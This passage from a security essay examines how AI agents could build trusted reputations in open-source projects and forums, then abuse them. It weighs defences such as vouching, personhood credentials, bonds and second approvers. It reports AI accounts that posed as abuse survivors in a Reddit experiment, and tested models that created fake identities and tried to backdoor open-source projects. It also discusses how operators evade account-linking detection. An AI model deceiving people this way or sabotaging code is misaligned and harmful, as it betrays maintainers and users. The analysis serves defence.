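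| Replies | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users' | 3% |
| AI, post only | 17% |
| AI, with personal details | 18% |
| AI, trained on winning comments | 9% |

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the results cover only 478 because the researchers left out posts that were later deleted. If unpersuaded posters were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's rates are too high.

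The accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, and the researchers say that no user suspected AI. Reddit's own systems seem to have been better at detecting the accounts, since Reddit banned 21 of the 34. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* gives the number of accounts as 13, apparently counting only those that were not banned.

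The forum's moderators were furious when they found out. Their rules forbid AI-generated comments, and the accounts had claimed experiences that no model has. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that posed as a survivor of statutory rape, one that wrote as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible.

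Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that a university ethics commission had given the principal investigator a formal warning. The commission also judged the risks minimal and thought suppressing publication would be disproportionate. A moderator replied that the forum often helps researchers who ask first. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's top lawyer then said the company was considering legal action, and that the university said the results would not be published.

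I think most readers would side with the moderators, at least on consent. Posters had agreed to hear other people's arguments, but they hadn't agreed to let a stranger guess their ethnicity.

The experiment shows that AI-written contributions can earn standing for months from people who would object if they knew an AI wrote them. It is only partial evidence that AI agents could build trust in order to abuse it. Karma gives nobody authority over a forum, and these weren't autonomous agents, since a person approved every comment.

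### Many records and few reviewers

More computing power can produce more pull requests without adding volunteers to review them. If a convincing record took 40 reviewed contributions, and each review took half an hour, fifty records would take 1,000 hours of reviewers' time.

An operator can make that total manageable by spreading the records over 50 projects. Each project would then spend 20 hours over a year, or about 23 minutes a week, which is too little for maintainers to notice. If 20 operators did this to the same projects, each project would lose nearly eight hours a week, and many would probably stop accepting outsiders' work, as tldraw has. Maintainers' limited time therefore restricts how many operators can use the strategy at once, but does little to stop the first ones.

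### Who keeps to the plan

In the simplest arrangement, only the operator knows the plan, and the agents do the work. An agent could fix bugs for a year without being told the purpose, then receive a different instruction on the last day. The Zurich researchers weren't preparing an attack, but they showed that an operator can run several AI accounts for months while hiding the purpose from everyone around them. Staying in character doesn't seem difficult either. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that models given a persona kept to it almost too consistently across conversations.

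There is less evidence that an agent would keep to such a plan by itself. The most relevant comes from AISI's simulated tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges* (Gooding, 2026) describes the assignment as a capture-the-flag challenge, a hacking exercise with a hidden target. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, earlier attempts at these challenges had failed, and internet access appeared to be available by accident. In fact, other models simulated every tool, so Astra couldn't reach anything real.

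Astra targeted simulated open-source projects outside its assignment. It created fake identities and submitted legitimate contributions to build trust before trying to get malicious code accepted. So an agent can adopt this strategy while pursuing another goal. The tests don't show that Astra would be patient, because a simulated maintainer can answer immediately, while Collin took months.

The longest comparable effort by an agent on the real internet was in AISI's July incident. It lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A plan that only the agent holds would have to survive new instructions, new model versions and closed accounts. The agent could pass the plan from one run to the next in written notes, much as later agents in that incident found and reused the first agent's accounts. But the operator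 can also read such notes and might stop the plan.

### Promotion without a fresh check

Some institutions grant some powers automatically. Wikipedia's software, for example, grants extended confirmed status whether or not anyone has read the account's edits. But these powers are modest, and people usually decide who gets the dangerous ones.

How much protection that gives depends on what those people look at. Wikipedia voters examined Eostrix and Lourdes at length, but mostly by reading more of the record each account had built for them. One persistent committee member stopped Eostrix, and nothing stopped Lourdes. In a small software project, the only check may be one tired person's opinion. AISI wrote of its own incident that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

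None of this is new. Agents make the weakness more important by increasing the number of good records that institutions have to judge.

### Fifty personas

Suppose an operator runs 50 personas, and each has a 2% chance of carrying out a successful attack. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Now suppose that the personas share some trace, such as a payment account, and that nine times in ten it exposes all of them before any can strike. The chance of a success falls to 0.1 × 0.64, or about 6%, which is roughly what three independent personas would achieve. Even a thousand personas couldn't raise the chance above 10%.

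In the earlier invented example, a convincing record costs $20,000 and a successful attack is worth $1 million. Fifty records would cost $1 million, but a 64% chance of success is worth only about $640,000. If agents could build each record for $1,000, the operator would spend only $50,000 for the same chance. With the shared trace, the attempt would be worth only about $64,000, slightly more than the records cost.

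This assumes that somebody finds the trace before the first attack. If investigators find it only afterwards, the operator still has a 64% chance of that first success and loses only the chance of later ones.

### What might link them

Operators who run many accounts carelessly are easy to find. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found an identical message posted 2,411 times under 136 names. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) flagged 66% of 174,458 agent accounts as puppets, and a manual check of 200 flagged accounts confirmed 94%. Nearly all the flags came from near-identical posts or from posts less than a second apart. An operator whose personas pose as human volunteers would avoid both patterns. *TeleTwin* (2026) points out that language models can word every message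 in a campaign differently at no cost.

Writing style is harder to disguise, but it mostly identifies the tool. Ghaleb trained a program on 33,580 pull requests by five coding agents, after removing the agents' names and automatic signatures. The program identified the right agent with a score of 0.96 out of 1, on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken attributions. It separated agents' pull requests from human ones with a score of 0.89. Almost all of the signal came from how the agents described their changes rather than from the code.

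This would help a maintainer who doubts that a newcomer is human, but it would help much less in linking two newcomers to one operator. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of the agents' pull requests in the data, so two accounts that both write like Codex are probably unrelated.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to link accounts belonging to the same person. They split 5,000 Reddit users' histories into two parts at least a year apart, and used language models to search 10,000 candidates for each user's second part. The system matched about a third of the users when it was set so that 99% of its matches were correct.

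In another test, on people who discuss films, the system found 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves of their history and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90% of its matches correct. Longer records make accounts easier to match, which is a problem for a strategy that depends on them. But these were human accounts, and the models relied on details such as people's interests and life stories. An operator can invent a different life story for each persona, and nobody seems to have tested the method on such personas.

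*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a closer problem, linking separate attacks on AI systems to a single attacker. When the method scored one pair of sessions from the same attacker and one unrelated pair, it gave the related pair the higher score 82% of the time. The benchmark was artificial, and the method used logs of tool use that a maintainer would never see.

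Even a fairly good method would struggle to screen all newcomers. Suppose one operator runs 50 of a platform's 5,000 new accounts, and a test compares every pair of accounts to see whether the same operator runs both. It flags half of the linked pairs and 5% of the others. Of about 12.5 million pairs, 1,225 are linked. The test would flag some 600 linked pairs and 625,000 unrelated ones, so only about one flagged pair in a thousand would be linked.

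If investigators already know one of the 50 personas, they need only compare it with the other 4,999 accounts. The same test would then flag about 25 real partners and 250 innocent accounts, so about one in 11 flagged accounts would be a real partner. A human investigator could check that many. Linking therefore works much better after somebody has caught the first persona, which may not happen until after the first attack. In the Zurich case, banning 21 accounts apparently didn't lead Reddit to the other 13.

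The company that supplies the model may have better evidence of who runs an agent. Most capable agents run on models hosted by firms such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which log each request under a customer's account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an authorised investigator place distinctive content where a suspect agent will read it, then ask the firm to search its logs for that content. If one customer account ran fifty personas, this method would trace them all to that account.

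This works only if someone already has a suspicion and a firm is willing to search. It doesn't cover operators who run the model on their own machines, and they have the most to hide. A customer may also have opened an account under a false name.

### Human and agent cases compared

| Case | Duration | Personas | Labour | Accountability | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | 29 months | Jia Tan and probably several helpers | Skilled programming, before agents could do it | Nobody identified | A developer investigated slow logins |
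| Eostrix | 2 years | One, allegedly run by a banned editor | 48 to 700 hours, by readers' estimates | Account blocked | A committee member kept investigating |
| Lourdes | 8 years | One, after earlier banned accounts | Years of editing | Account blocked | Its owner confessed |
| Zurich experiment | 4 months | 13 that lasted | Models wrote, people approved | Formal warning, threat of legal action | The researchers disclosed it |
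| Kai Gritun | 2 weeks of reported activity | One | An agent | None reported | It emailed a maintainer to offer its services |
| AISI incident | 34 hours | At least two | An agent | AISI published a report and tightened its tests | AISI's security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor |

As of December 2026, no AI agent is confirmed to have built trust in an open institution and then abused it. The Zurich accounts earned standing but didn't use it for a separate harmful act. Kai Gritun did real work, and nobody has shown that it caused harm. The agent in the AISI incident attempted harm without first building a track record. Astra attempted both steps, but only in a simulation.

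In May 2026, the maintainers of RubyGems, which distributes packages for the Ruby programming language, suspended new account registrations because of apparently malicious activity. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that researchers believe OpenAI's agents were responsible. Even if they are right, nothing in the report suggests that the agents had built up trust first.

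The absence of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the agents in the table either disclosed that they were agents or belonged to organisations that admitted running them. Jia Tan contributed for 28 months before attacking, so an agent that began fixing bugs in early 2026 might not have attacked yet. Until it did, its record would look like any other good contributor's.

### Stealing a reputation instead

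Attackers may have little reason to spend a year earning a reputation if they can steal one in an afternoon. In September 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm by stealing developers' login credentials and using them to publish infected versions of those developers' packages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. No impostor who slowly earned trust in open source is known to have compromised nearly as many.

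Stealing an account is the better choice for an attacker who wants to do a lot of damage quickly, and it will probably remain the more common one. But the owner may notice and take the account back, and the thief has to imitate the owner's established manner. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes software that looks for sudden changes in a user's writing, which can mean that somebody has sold or automated the account. An account that an agent has used from the beginning has no such change.

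An earned position is also likely to last longer than a stolen one. Jia Tan controlled releases for 11 months before the attack, and someone using a stolen account could hardly have counted on that much time. Stronger login security would make accounts harder to steal, and so make earning trust more attractive by comparison.

### When anyone can make a record

Neil calls successful contributions to open-source projects "a kind of currency". If anyone can produce them at will, people should stop treating them as a reason to trust a contributor, and an operator who has built 50 good records may find that they no longer earn any trust.

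The earlier example of the five correct fixes shows how fast this could happen. Those fixes multiplied the odds that their author was competent by more than 1,800, because incompetent programmers got only two in ten right. If an incompetent newcomer with an agent gets eight in ten right, the same five fixes multiply the odds by only 1.8. The project still gets five good fixes, but its maintainers learn very little about whether the newcomer could look after the code without the agent.

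This does limit the strategy, although institutions may take years to adjust. People were gaming these records before agents could do much of the work. *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2024) reports a warning about GitHub users who inflated their standing through discussions that had already closed. Records that predate capable agents may also become more valuable as new records lose value, which would give thieves another reason to steal old accounts.

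Honest newcomers lose the most, because they have no old record and the usual way of building a new one no longer convinces people. When RubyGems suspended registrations, it shut out whoever was behind the attack, but also every beginner who wanted to publish a first package that week. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University raised a similar worry about r/changemyview, asking whether people there would still trust that they weren't talking to bots.

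Asking newcomers for more of the same work, the obvious response, favours the agents. A student who contributes one good fix a week would need almost a year to make fifty, while an agent might need a week.

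## Systems that make identities costly or accountable

If maintainers can no longer learn much about a newcomer from extra work, an institution can ask for something that agents can't produce by working, such as a member's endorsement, an in-person visit, a passport or a deposit. A good requirement would be very hard to meet for an operator with a thousand agents and easy for an honest newcomer. Ideally it would also stop an operator who patiently builds trust through a single persona. Computer scientists showed in the early 2000s that an institution can achieve little without such requirements.

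### Telling two accounts from two people

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asks how a computer that knows others only through their messages can be sure that two names belong to different parties. A central authority could certify the names. Without one, the computer can test them itself or rely on names it has already accepted to vouch for them. To test two names, it sets a task that one party couldn't manage alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

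Douceur proves that an attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass such tests as *ρ* participants. He also proves that unless all the tests happen at once, anyone can pass as any number of participants by taking them one after another.

Asking newcomers for bug fixes is a test of this kind. An operator whose agents can do the work of a thousand volunteers can pass as a thousand people. Projects also accept newcomers as they arrive, so even an operator with one agent could build one persona after another.

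Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, suggests limiting every account to the pace at which a person could work. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so a 7,000-word paper takes roughly half an hour, and a review submitted five minutes after the reviewer first opened the paper can't be based on a full reading. But the limit applies to each account separately, so an operator with a thousand accounts can submit a thousand times as many reviews. Prost concludes that such limits work only if identities cost something.

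Douceur concludes that a large system can't rule out Sybil attacks without a central authority, except under unrealistic conditions. However, *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way for that authority to make sure each person gets only one certificate.

### Scores that extra accounts can't raise

An institution could tolerate false accounts if they didn't improve anyone's reputation. Suppose members rate how much they trust one another, and a formula turns these ratings into a score for each account. The formula is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of trust, so that renaming accounts doesn't change their scores. A plain average of everybody's ratings, like the one in ERC-8004, is symmetric. The formula is Sybil-proof if extra accounts can't help an attacker. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) distinguishes value-Sybil-proof formulas, under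 which extra accounts can't raise the attacker's score, from rank-Sybil-proof ones, under which they can't help the attacker catch up with anyone who was ahead.

The central result, from *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005), is that no symmetric formula is Sybil-proof unless it never ranks anyone above anyone else.

The proof works by copying the network. Suppose a forum has 100 members, with Ann at the top and Mal near the bottom. Mal registers 100 new accounts, one to imitate each member, and has them state the same trust in one another as the real members do. Nothing connects the copy to the original. Swapping every member with their double would leave the pattern of trust unchanged, so a symmetric formula must give Ann and her double equal scores. Mal controls Ann's double, and so has an account that scores as high as any real member's. Loiseau adds that the result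 holds even if the attacker may create only one extra account, although this needs a different proof.

In 2005, a convincing copy of a whole forum would have taken a lot of typing. Agents could now fill one with plausible conversations.

Formulas that start from a particular member can avoid the problem. A common one, max-flow, treats each statement of trust as a pipe of limited capacity and calculates how much water could flow from a known member to the account being assessed. Suppose Ann, the known member, trusts Ben with 5 units. Ben trusts Cal with 4 and Mal with 2, and nobody else has stated any trust. Mal then creates ten false accounts that each trust Mal with 5.

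| Account | Total trust received, before | Total trust received, after | Flow from Ann, before | Flow from Ann, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mal | 2 | 52 | 2 | 2 |

The false accounts take Mal from last place to first on total trust, but they don't affect the flow, because water from Ann can reach them only through Mal. Ben's pipe to Mal still carries 2, however many false accounts Mal adds. *MeritRank* (2022) gives the general rule that an account can gain no more from false accounts than it has contributed. *AgentValve* (2026) applies the same principle to payments between AI agents.

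Under max-flow, Mal can still declare 2 units of trust in each of fifty false accounts, and each of them then has a flow of 2 from Ann. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) objects that an attacker's accounts can together gain unlimited reputation this way, even though none of them scores higher than the attacker did. That would suit an operator who wants many moderately trusted personas.

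Stannat and colleagues also describe max-flow as rank-Sybil-proof, while Loiseau says it isn't. Loiseau seems to be right if members can withdraw their trust. Suppose Ann trusts Mal with 5 and Cal with 1, and Mal trusts Cal with 5. The maximum flow from Ann is 6 to Cal and 5 to Mal. If Mal stops trusting Cal, Cal's flow drops to 1 and Mal ranks above Cal.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of the idea on real data. It studies 66 million payments on x402, a system that lets software pay for online services, typically about a cent at a time. Its method starts from the providers a buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and recommends other providers that those customers use. A false customer counts only to the extent that it has spent money with a provider the buyer already pays. An attacker who spends *m* dollars with such providers can't raise its own provider's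 rating above *m*, however many accounts it opens.

With the best version of the method, putting a false provider at the top of the list for all 813 buyers in the test would cost an attacker $8,259, or 20% of everything those buyers had spent. If the system just counted shared customers, it would cost $358. The two approaches predicted which new provider a buyer would choose next about equally well (22.8% and 23.2% correct). The attacker's real loss could be smaller, because it would receive the services it paid for. The method also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because a new provider has no rating until one of those customers tries it.

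The proof assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's provider, because any such payment "would reflect genuine service, not manipulation". But a patient impostor could provide genuine service for a year and get a high rating, which it would deserve until it cheated. Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the days on which a customer had paid, which predicted buyers' choices best of all (25.5%) and would force an attacker to wait. They left this version out of their main cost estimates because they couldn't put a price on waiting, though it would probably cost an operator with agents little.

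### What each design costs

These formulas need a trusted starting point, and they don't cover how an institution should admit people. The main designs for admitting people place different burdens on an operator and on a newcomer.

| Design | An operator with a thousand agents | An honest newcomer | One patient persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching | Must deceive a few members, after which the personas may be able to vouch for one another | Must get to know a member | Earns a member's endorsement |
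| Proof of personhood | Must find a thousand people willing to lend or sell an identity | Must attend an event or satisfy an issuer | Uses the operator's own identity |
| Verified pseudonym | As above, and may lose each identity after one offence | As above, with less privacy if the issuer leaks data | Uses the operator's own identity |
| Legal identity check | Needs a thousand forged, borrowed or bought documents | Needs papers and gives up privacy | Passes, but the police may know whom to look for |
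| Bond | Must deposit a thousand bonds, and gets most of them back | Needs spare money | Deposits one bond |

### Vouching

In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch to help projects cope with worthless AI-generated pull requests. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, explains that people can't contribute to a project that uses the tool until someone vouches for them. Members vouch for people by commenting on GitHub, and can also block people by denouncing them. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds. Ghostty itself uses Vouch, so the tool has been used in practice against careless submissions, which are a different problem from impostors.

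The hard part for a newcomer is impressing somebody before sending any code. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* reports that projects can combine one another's vouch lists, so being vouched for once may be enough for several projects. An impostor can therefore seek a vouch from the least careful project on the network.

rosslazer's *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* describes a program that collects these lists from across GitHub and computes one score per person, giving more weight to vouches from projects with many stars. The plan was to let projects use this score to approve contributors automatically. An operator could set up a project, buy stars for it and vouch for its own personas. The program would have turned a local judgement by someone who knew the newcomer into a global score with the weakness that Cheng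 and Friedman identified.

The Linux distribution Debian has traditionally required applicants to have their cryptographic key signed by existing developers, normally after meeting them and showing an identity document. Applicants also need a member's recommendation and have to pass a review of their skills and their knowledge of the project's rules. An operator would have to send a person to a meeting for each persona, which is a serious obstacle to running a thousand, but also to honest people who live far from any Debian developer. A signed key shows who holds it, but not whether that person or an agent does the work, or why.

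Douceur shows that if two vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, an operator with two accepted accounts can use them to admit a third, and then as many more as it likes. Vouching is also vulnerable when members test newcomers at different times. If there are 300 members and any three can vouch for someone, an attacker with no more resources than an ordinary member can get 100 false identities accepted by dividing the members into groups of three and showing each group a different identity.

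Limiting how often each account can vouch for others would slow an operator who uses existing accounts to admit new ones. If each newcomer needed two vouchers and each account could vouch for three newcomers a year, an operator's two accounts could become five after one year and would take about seven years to pass a thousand. Investigators could also use the record of who vouched for whom to trace one persona to the others. To avoid this, a careful operator would have each persona win over different honest members, which takes more work.

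An institution can also punish members who vouch for impostors, as Shah and colleagues suggested for conference reviewers. The threat should make members more careful, but the safest choice for them is to vouch only for friends. A shy beginner in a country with few other contributors may then have nobody to vouch for them.

None of this would have helped much against Jia Tan, because Lasse Collin would have vouched for them. Kalu and colleagues argue that Jia Tan would have scored poorly on their proposed reputation measure. The GitHub account was created in January 2021, nine months before Jia Tan joined the project, and had made no public contributions in between. A reviewer in October 2021 could fairly have treated that as a warning sign. But many honest beginners also have new accounts and no past contributions, and Kalu and colleagues recommend extra checks for people with little history,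 not rejection. By early 2024, the sign would have been less useful because Jia Tan had built up a longer record.

### Proof that an account belongs to one person

Proof of personhood means showing that an account belongs to a person who has no other account on the same service, without necessarily identifying that person. *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms* (Ford and Strauss, 2008) proposes doing this through local parties held everywhere on the same day each year. Everyone who attends gets a certificate and a hand stamp that takes a few days to wear off, so nobody can collect a second certificate at another party.

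The certificate is a piece of paper with a login name and password for a server that the organisers run. When its holder signs up to Wikipedia, for example, Wikipedia sends them to this server, which confirms that they have a valid certificate and haven't already used it to open a Wikipedia account. The holder can have one account on each service, and the services can't tell which accounts belong to the same person. The organisers can't leak holders' names because they never ask for them.

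Ford and Strauss compare the scheme to a masked ball that admits no latecomers. The hosts can throw out a guest without unmasking them, and the guest can't come back in another costume. But someone who misbehaves online can return after the next year's party, so the scheme would limit a whitewasher to one new start a year. This is a weaker restriction than the irreplaceable pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick preferred.

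The cost looks modest. Ford and Strauss expect it to be similar to that of an election, which they put at $1–3 a voter in developed countries and $4–8 in stable countries with less electoral experience. They chose physical presence because some people have several phone numbers, credit cards or passports and others have none. Internet addresses are also unevenly distributed. In 1999, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rigged an online poll with the help of the university's nearly 17 million addresses, while people who share one address may find that a neighbour has already used their vote. Still, someone who is in hospital or can't get the day off can't attend a party.

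Dishonest organisers are a bigger worry because they could print more certificates than they had guests. A single corrupt party might supply a thousand personas. Ford and Strauss hope that groups of organisers would inspect one another, and each service would have to decide which groups to trust.

A well-known 2024 proposal for personhood credentials replaces the party with an issuer such as a government. The issuer gives each person at most one credential, and cryptography lets the holder prove to a website that they have one without revealing their name or linking their accounts on different sites. People were still recommending the idea as something to build in August 2026, when *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) listed one credential per person among its suggested controls.

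The same paper proposes tying every agent to the person responsible for it. Others could then see when many agents belong to one person, and ignore endorsements that all come from the same source. Honest people who run several agents wouldn't have to pretend that each one was human. A thousand personas run by one operator would count as one, unless the operator found other people to register them.

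Agents can't have personhood credentials of their own. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) observes that proofs based on bodies or social connections don't work for software that an operator can copy at almost no cost. It suggests identifying the underlying model, having operators vouch for their agents, or requiring collateral. It says no current standard can guarantee that seemingly separate AI agents are actually separate.

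The main weakness of personhood schemes is that people can sell or rent out their certificates, which is easy when a certificate is just a password. If a certificate rented for $20 a year, the fifty personas in the earlier example would cost $1,000 a year, compared with $50,000 for building their records. A service could require a new scan of the holder's face at every login, but this would annoy honest users and compromise their privacy. It also wouldn't stop someone from logging in and then letting an agent do the work.

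### Verified pseudonyms and legal names

An institution can also try to give people something to lose. In *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, Makridis (2026) proposes that users prove privately that they are real and unique, then take part under a lasting pseudonym. Their good standing is recorded in a credential they can't transfer, which might give them access to certain spaces or a say in how the community runs. They lose these benefits if they break the rules.

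Makridis's model predicts better behaviour when penalties stay attached to a persistent identity and people value being able to use that identity later. This is plausible for the paper's main concerns, such as harassment and ban evasion, because someone who enjoys quarrelling on a forum wants to remain on it. But a saboteur needs the identity only until the attack, so the threat of losing it afterwards may be a weak deterrent. Making standing non-transferable should at least hinder the trade in aged accounts, although a seller could still hand over the password.

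The proposal is a theoretical framework, so there are no results from running it. It would also make moderators' mistakes more serious, because a wrongly banned person with only one permitted identity could not open another account, as they could in an open system. An appeals process is therefore more important under this scheme.

Checking legal names goes further because it may tell the police where to look, which is probably its greatest value against the long con. An ordinary thief may hesitate to attack a project that has seen their passport. But a government that wants a backdoor can issue its own agents real passports in false names, and a criminal in a country that won't extradite them may not mind being identified. A check can also be weak, as it was with the email addresses of the false reviewers at OpenReview.

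South Korea required popular websites to verify users against resident registration numbers or similar credentials before letting them post, and to keep the records for a time. By 2012, commenting had declined, but nobody had shown convincingly that malicious posts had fallen by much. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down that year. It accepted that the aim was legitimate but thought less intrusive measures were available, such as deleting posts and tracing offenders afterwards.

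That law dealt with abusive comments, so it is only indirect evidence about impostors in software projects. But identity checks would cause similar problems there. A store of identity documents is a target for thieves, and volunteers who write privacy software under a repressive government have good reason not to be in it. A project that demanded passports would also exclude people who don't have one. It might make more sense to check only the few people who can publish releases. The project would already know most of them, but even this could drive away a good maintainer who needs to stay anonymous.

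### Bonds

Contributors can post a bond without identity documents or introductions. If a project requires a $100 bond from each contributor, forfeited for misconduct, an operator with a thousand personas must put up $100,000 but gets it back for every persona that behaves. At a 5% annual cost of capital, the thousand bonds cost $5,000 a year. A single persona that behaves well until it attacks costs $5 a year, plus the $100 it forfeits in the attack. Even a $100 bond may be more than a student can spare, and raising it to match what a trusted account could steal, as the threshold worked out earlier requires, would exclude most volunteers.

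Existing systems use stakes in more limited ways. Prost describes how the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow deducts one reputation point from users when they vote down an answer. An honest newcomer earns reputation through effort instead of money, and the deduction is small enough that people still vote. On Steemit, a social network built on a blockchain, a vote counts for more if the voter has staked more of the site's currency. This lets rich users buy influence, and Prost reports that bots cast many of the negative votes. A deposit protects an institution only if users stand to lose it, so it shouldn't also give them more power.

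Someone must also decide when a participant forfeits the bond. For very small transactions, the judging can cost more than the sale. Ramji and colleagues note that third-party evaluators of agents' work may require a minimum of $1, while a typical payment is one cent. Prost designed a system in which reviewers stake their reputations on their judgements, but found in simulations that it could rarely settle criticisms because the evidence needed was seldom available.

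Software projects would have the same difficulty with security holes, which can be deliberate or accidental. If a project keeps the bond whenever a contributor introduces a serious bug, careful people may stop working on the riskiest code. If it keeps the bond only when it can prove intent, a saboteur whose bug could pass for a mistake will usually get the money back.

### What a single identity is still worth

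If an authority could give everyone exactly one identity, which they could never sell or lend, the operator with fifty personas would be down to one. In the earlier example, this would cut the chance of a successful attack from 64% to 2%. But the operator would still have good reason to try if success were worth $1 million, because a 2% chance would be worth $20,000 and agents might build the record for $1,000.

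The rule would have taken away some of the xz attacker's advantages. If Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens were false personas, the rule would have stopped one person from inventing them to complain on the mailing list, and Collin might have felt less pressure to promote somebody. But Jia Tan's patches would have looked the same, and Collin would have learned from a credential only that a real person had sent them.

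## Systems that limit what a good record can buy

An institution can also assume that some of its trusted members are impostors and limit the damage any trusted member could do, without needing to know which ones are honest. The operator in the last example had a single persona with a 2% chance of success, so the $1,000 record stops being worthwhile once a successful attack is worth less than $50,000.

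Open source is far from having such limits. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils. For 11 months before the attack, Jia Tan could publish new versions of XZ Utils without asking anyone.

### A second approver

The most familiar limit is a rule that someone other than the author must approve each change. GitHub lets projects require a set number of approvals before a change enters the main code, an option that *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer et al., 2024) discusses among possible defences against the xz attack. Under such a rule, Jia Tan would have needed someone else's approval for the hidden code.

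The obvious approver was Lasse Collin, who had promoted Jia Tan because he couldn't keep up with the work. Another candidate would have been a persona. Hans Jansen submitted the speed improvement that the backdoor later needed, and Jia Tan merged it. If one operator ran both accounts, the change satisfied a two-person rule with one person. (Collin did rework that change, but the rule wouldn't have required him to look at it.)

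Choosing approvers at random makes it harder for one operator's personas to approve each other's work. Suppose a project has ten maintainers, two of them personas of the same operator. If authors choose their own approvers, one persona can always ask the other, but if software picks at random from the other nine maintainers, it will pick the second persona only one time in nine. *AgentReputation* recommends random assignment of verifiers for the same reason. Random choice doesn't help a project with only two maintainers, because each is the only possible approver for the other.

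Even an independent approver can miss a change that weakens security. In November 2021, Jia Tan's account sent another project, libarchive, a change that replaced a function with a less secure one. Lins and colleagues report that libarchive's maintainers approved it without noticing anything suspicious, and that it remains unclear whether the change was related to the backdoor.

Experiments suggest that such misses are common. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code containing a well-known kind of security flaw. They then told participants that there was a flaw and let them look again. Sixty still couldn't find it. If each reviewer independently had a 41% chance of missing a flaw, two reviewers would both miss it 17% of the time. In practice they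 would probably do worse, because people usually have trouble seeing the same flaws.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment with 150 participants, in which asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a checklist made no significant difference. A project could therefore improve its second approvals just by telling the approver to look for harm. However, both experiments used flaws of the kind that programmers introduce by accident, and a saboteur would presumably choose something harder to spot.

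The main burden of a second approval is the time it takes volunteers. If a project merges 2,000 changes a year and each takes half an hour to check, the rule adds 1,000 hours of work, about half a full-time job. Projects may need outside help to manage this. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* describes a fund that gives each project $10,000 and a three-week course. According to Plushcap's summary of that post, 92% of the projects in one session switched on key security features, including protection for their main code. These projects had money and expert help, and switching on protection doesn't necessarily mean requiring a second approval. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers* (2024) reports that maintainers elsewhere often leave such features off because they don't know about them or think them unnecessary.

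### Writing code and releasing it

A second approver for every change to the public repository would still have missed an important part of the xz attack. The hidden code was in the repository, disguised as test data, but the file that activated it was only in the release archive, which Jia Tan prepared and uploaded separately.

A project can prevent this by giving the right to change code and the right to publish releases to different people. If Collin had kept the right to publish and built version 5.6.0 directly from the repository, the release would have lacked the activating file unless Jia Tan had put it in the repository, where other people could have read it. Collin's health was a reason not to leave him with more work, but a machine can build the releases. Lins and colleagues suggest that platforms such as GitHub mark release archives uploaded by hand as less trustworthy and encourage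 projects to build archives automatically.

If Dominic Tarr had kept the sole right to publish event-stream, the thief would have had to ask him to release the malicious version, though Tarr might have done so without reading it.

The same principle applies outside software. A journal editor who both chooses the reviewers and makes the decision can accept a bad paper without help. If a colleague chose the reviewers, a corrupt editor would need an accomplice or unusually careless reviewers.

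### Checking that the program matches its source

Most people install programs that somebody else has built from the source code. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source gets a byte-for-byte identical file. Outsiders can then check that the published program comes from the public code.

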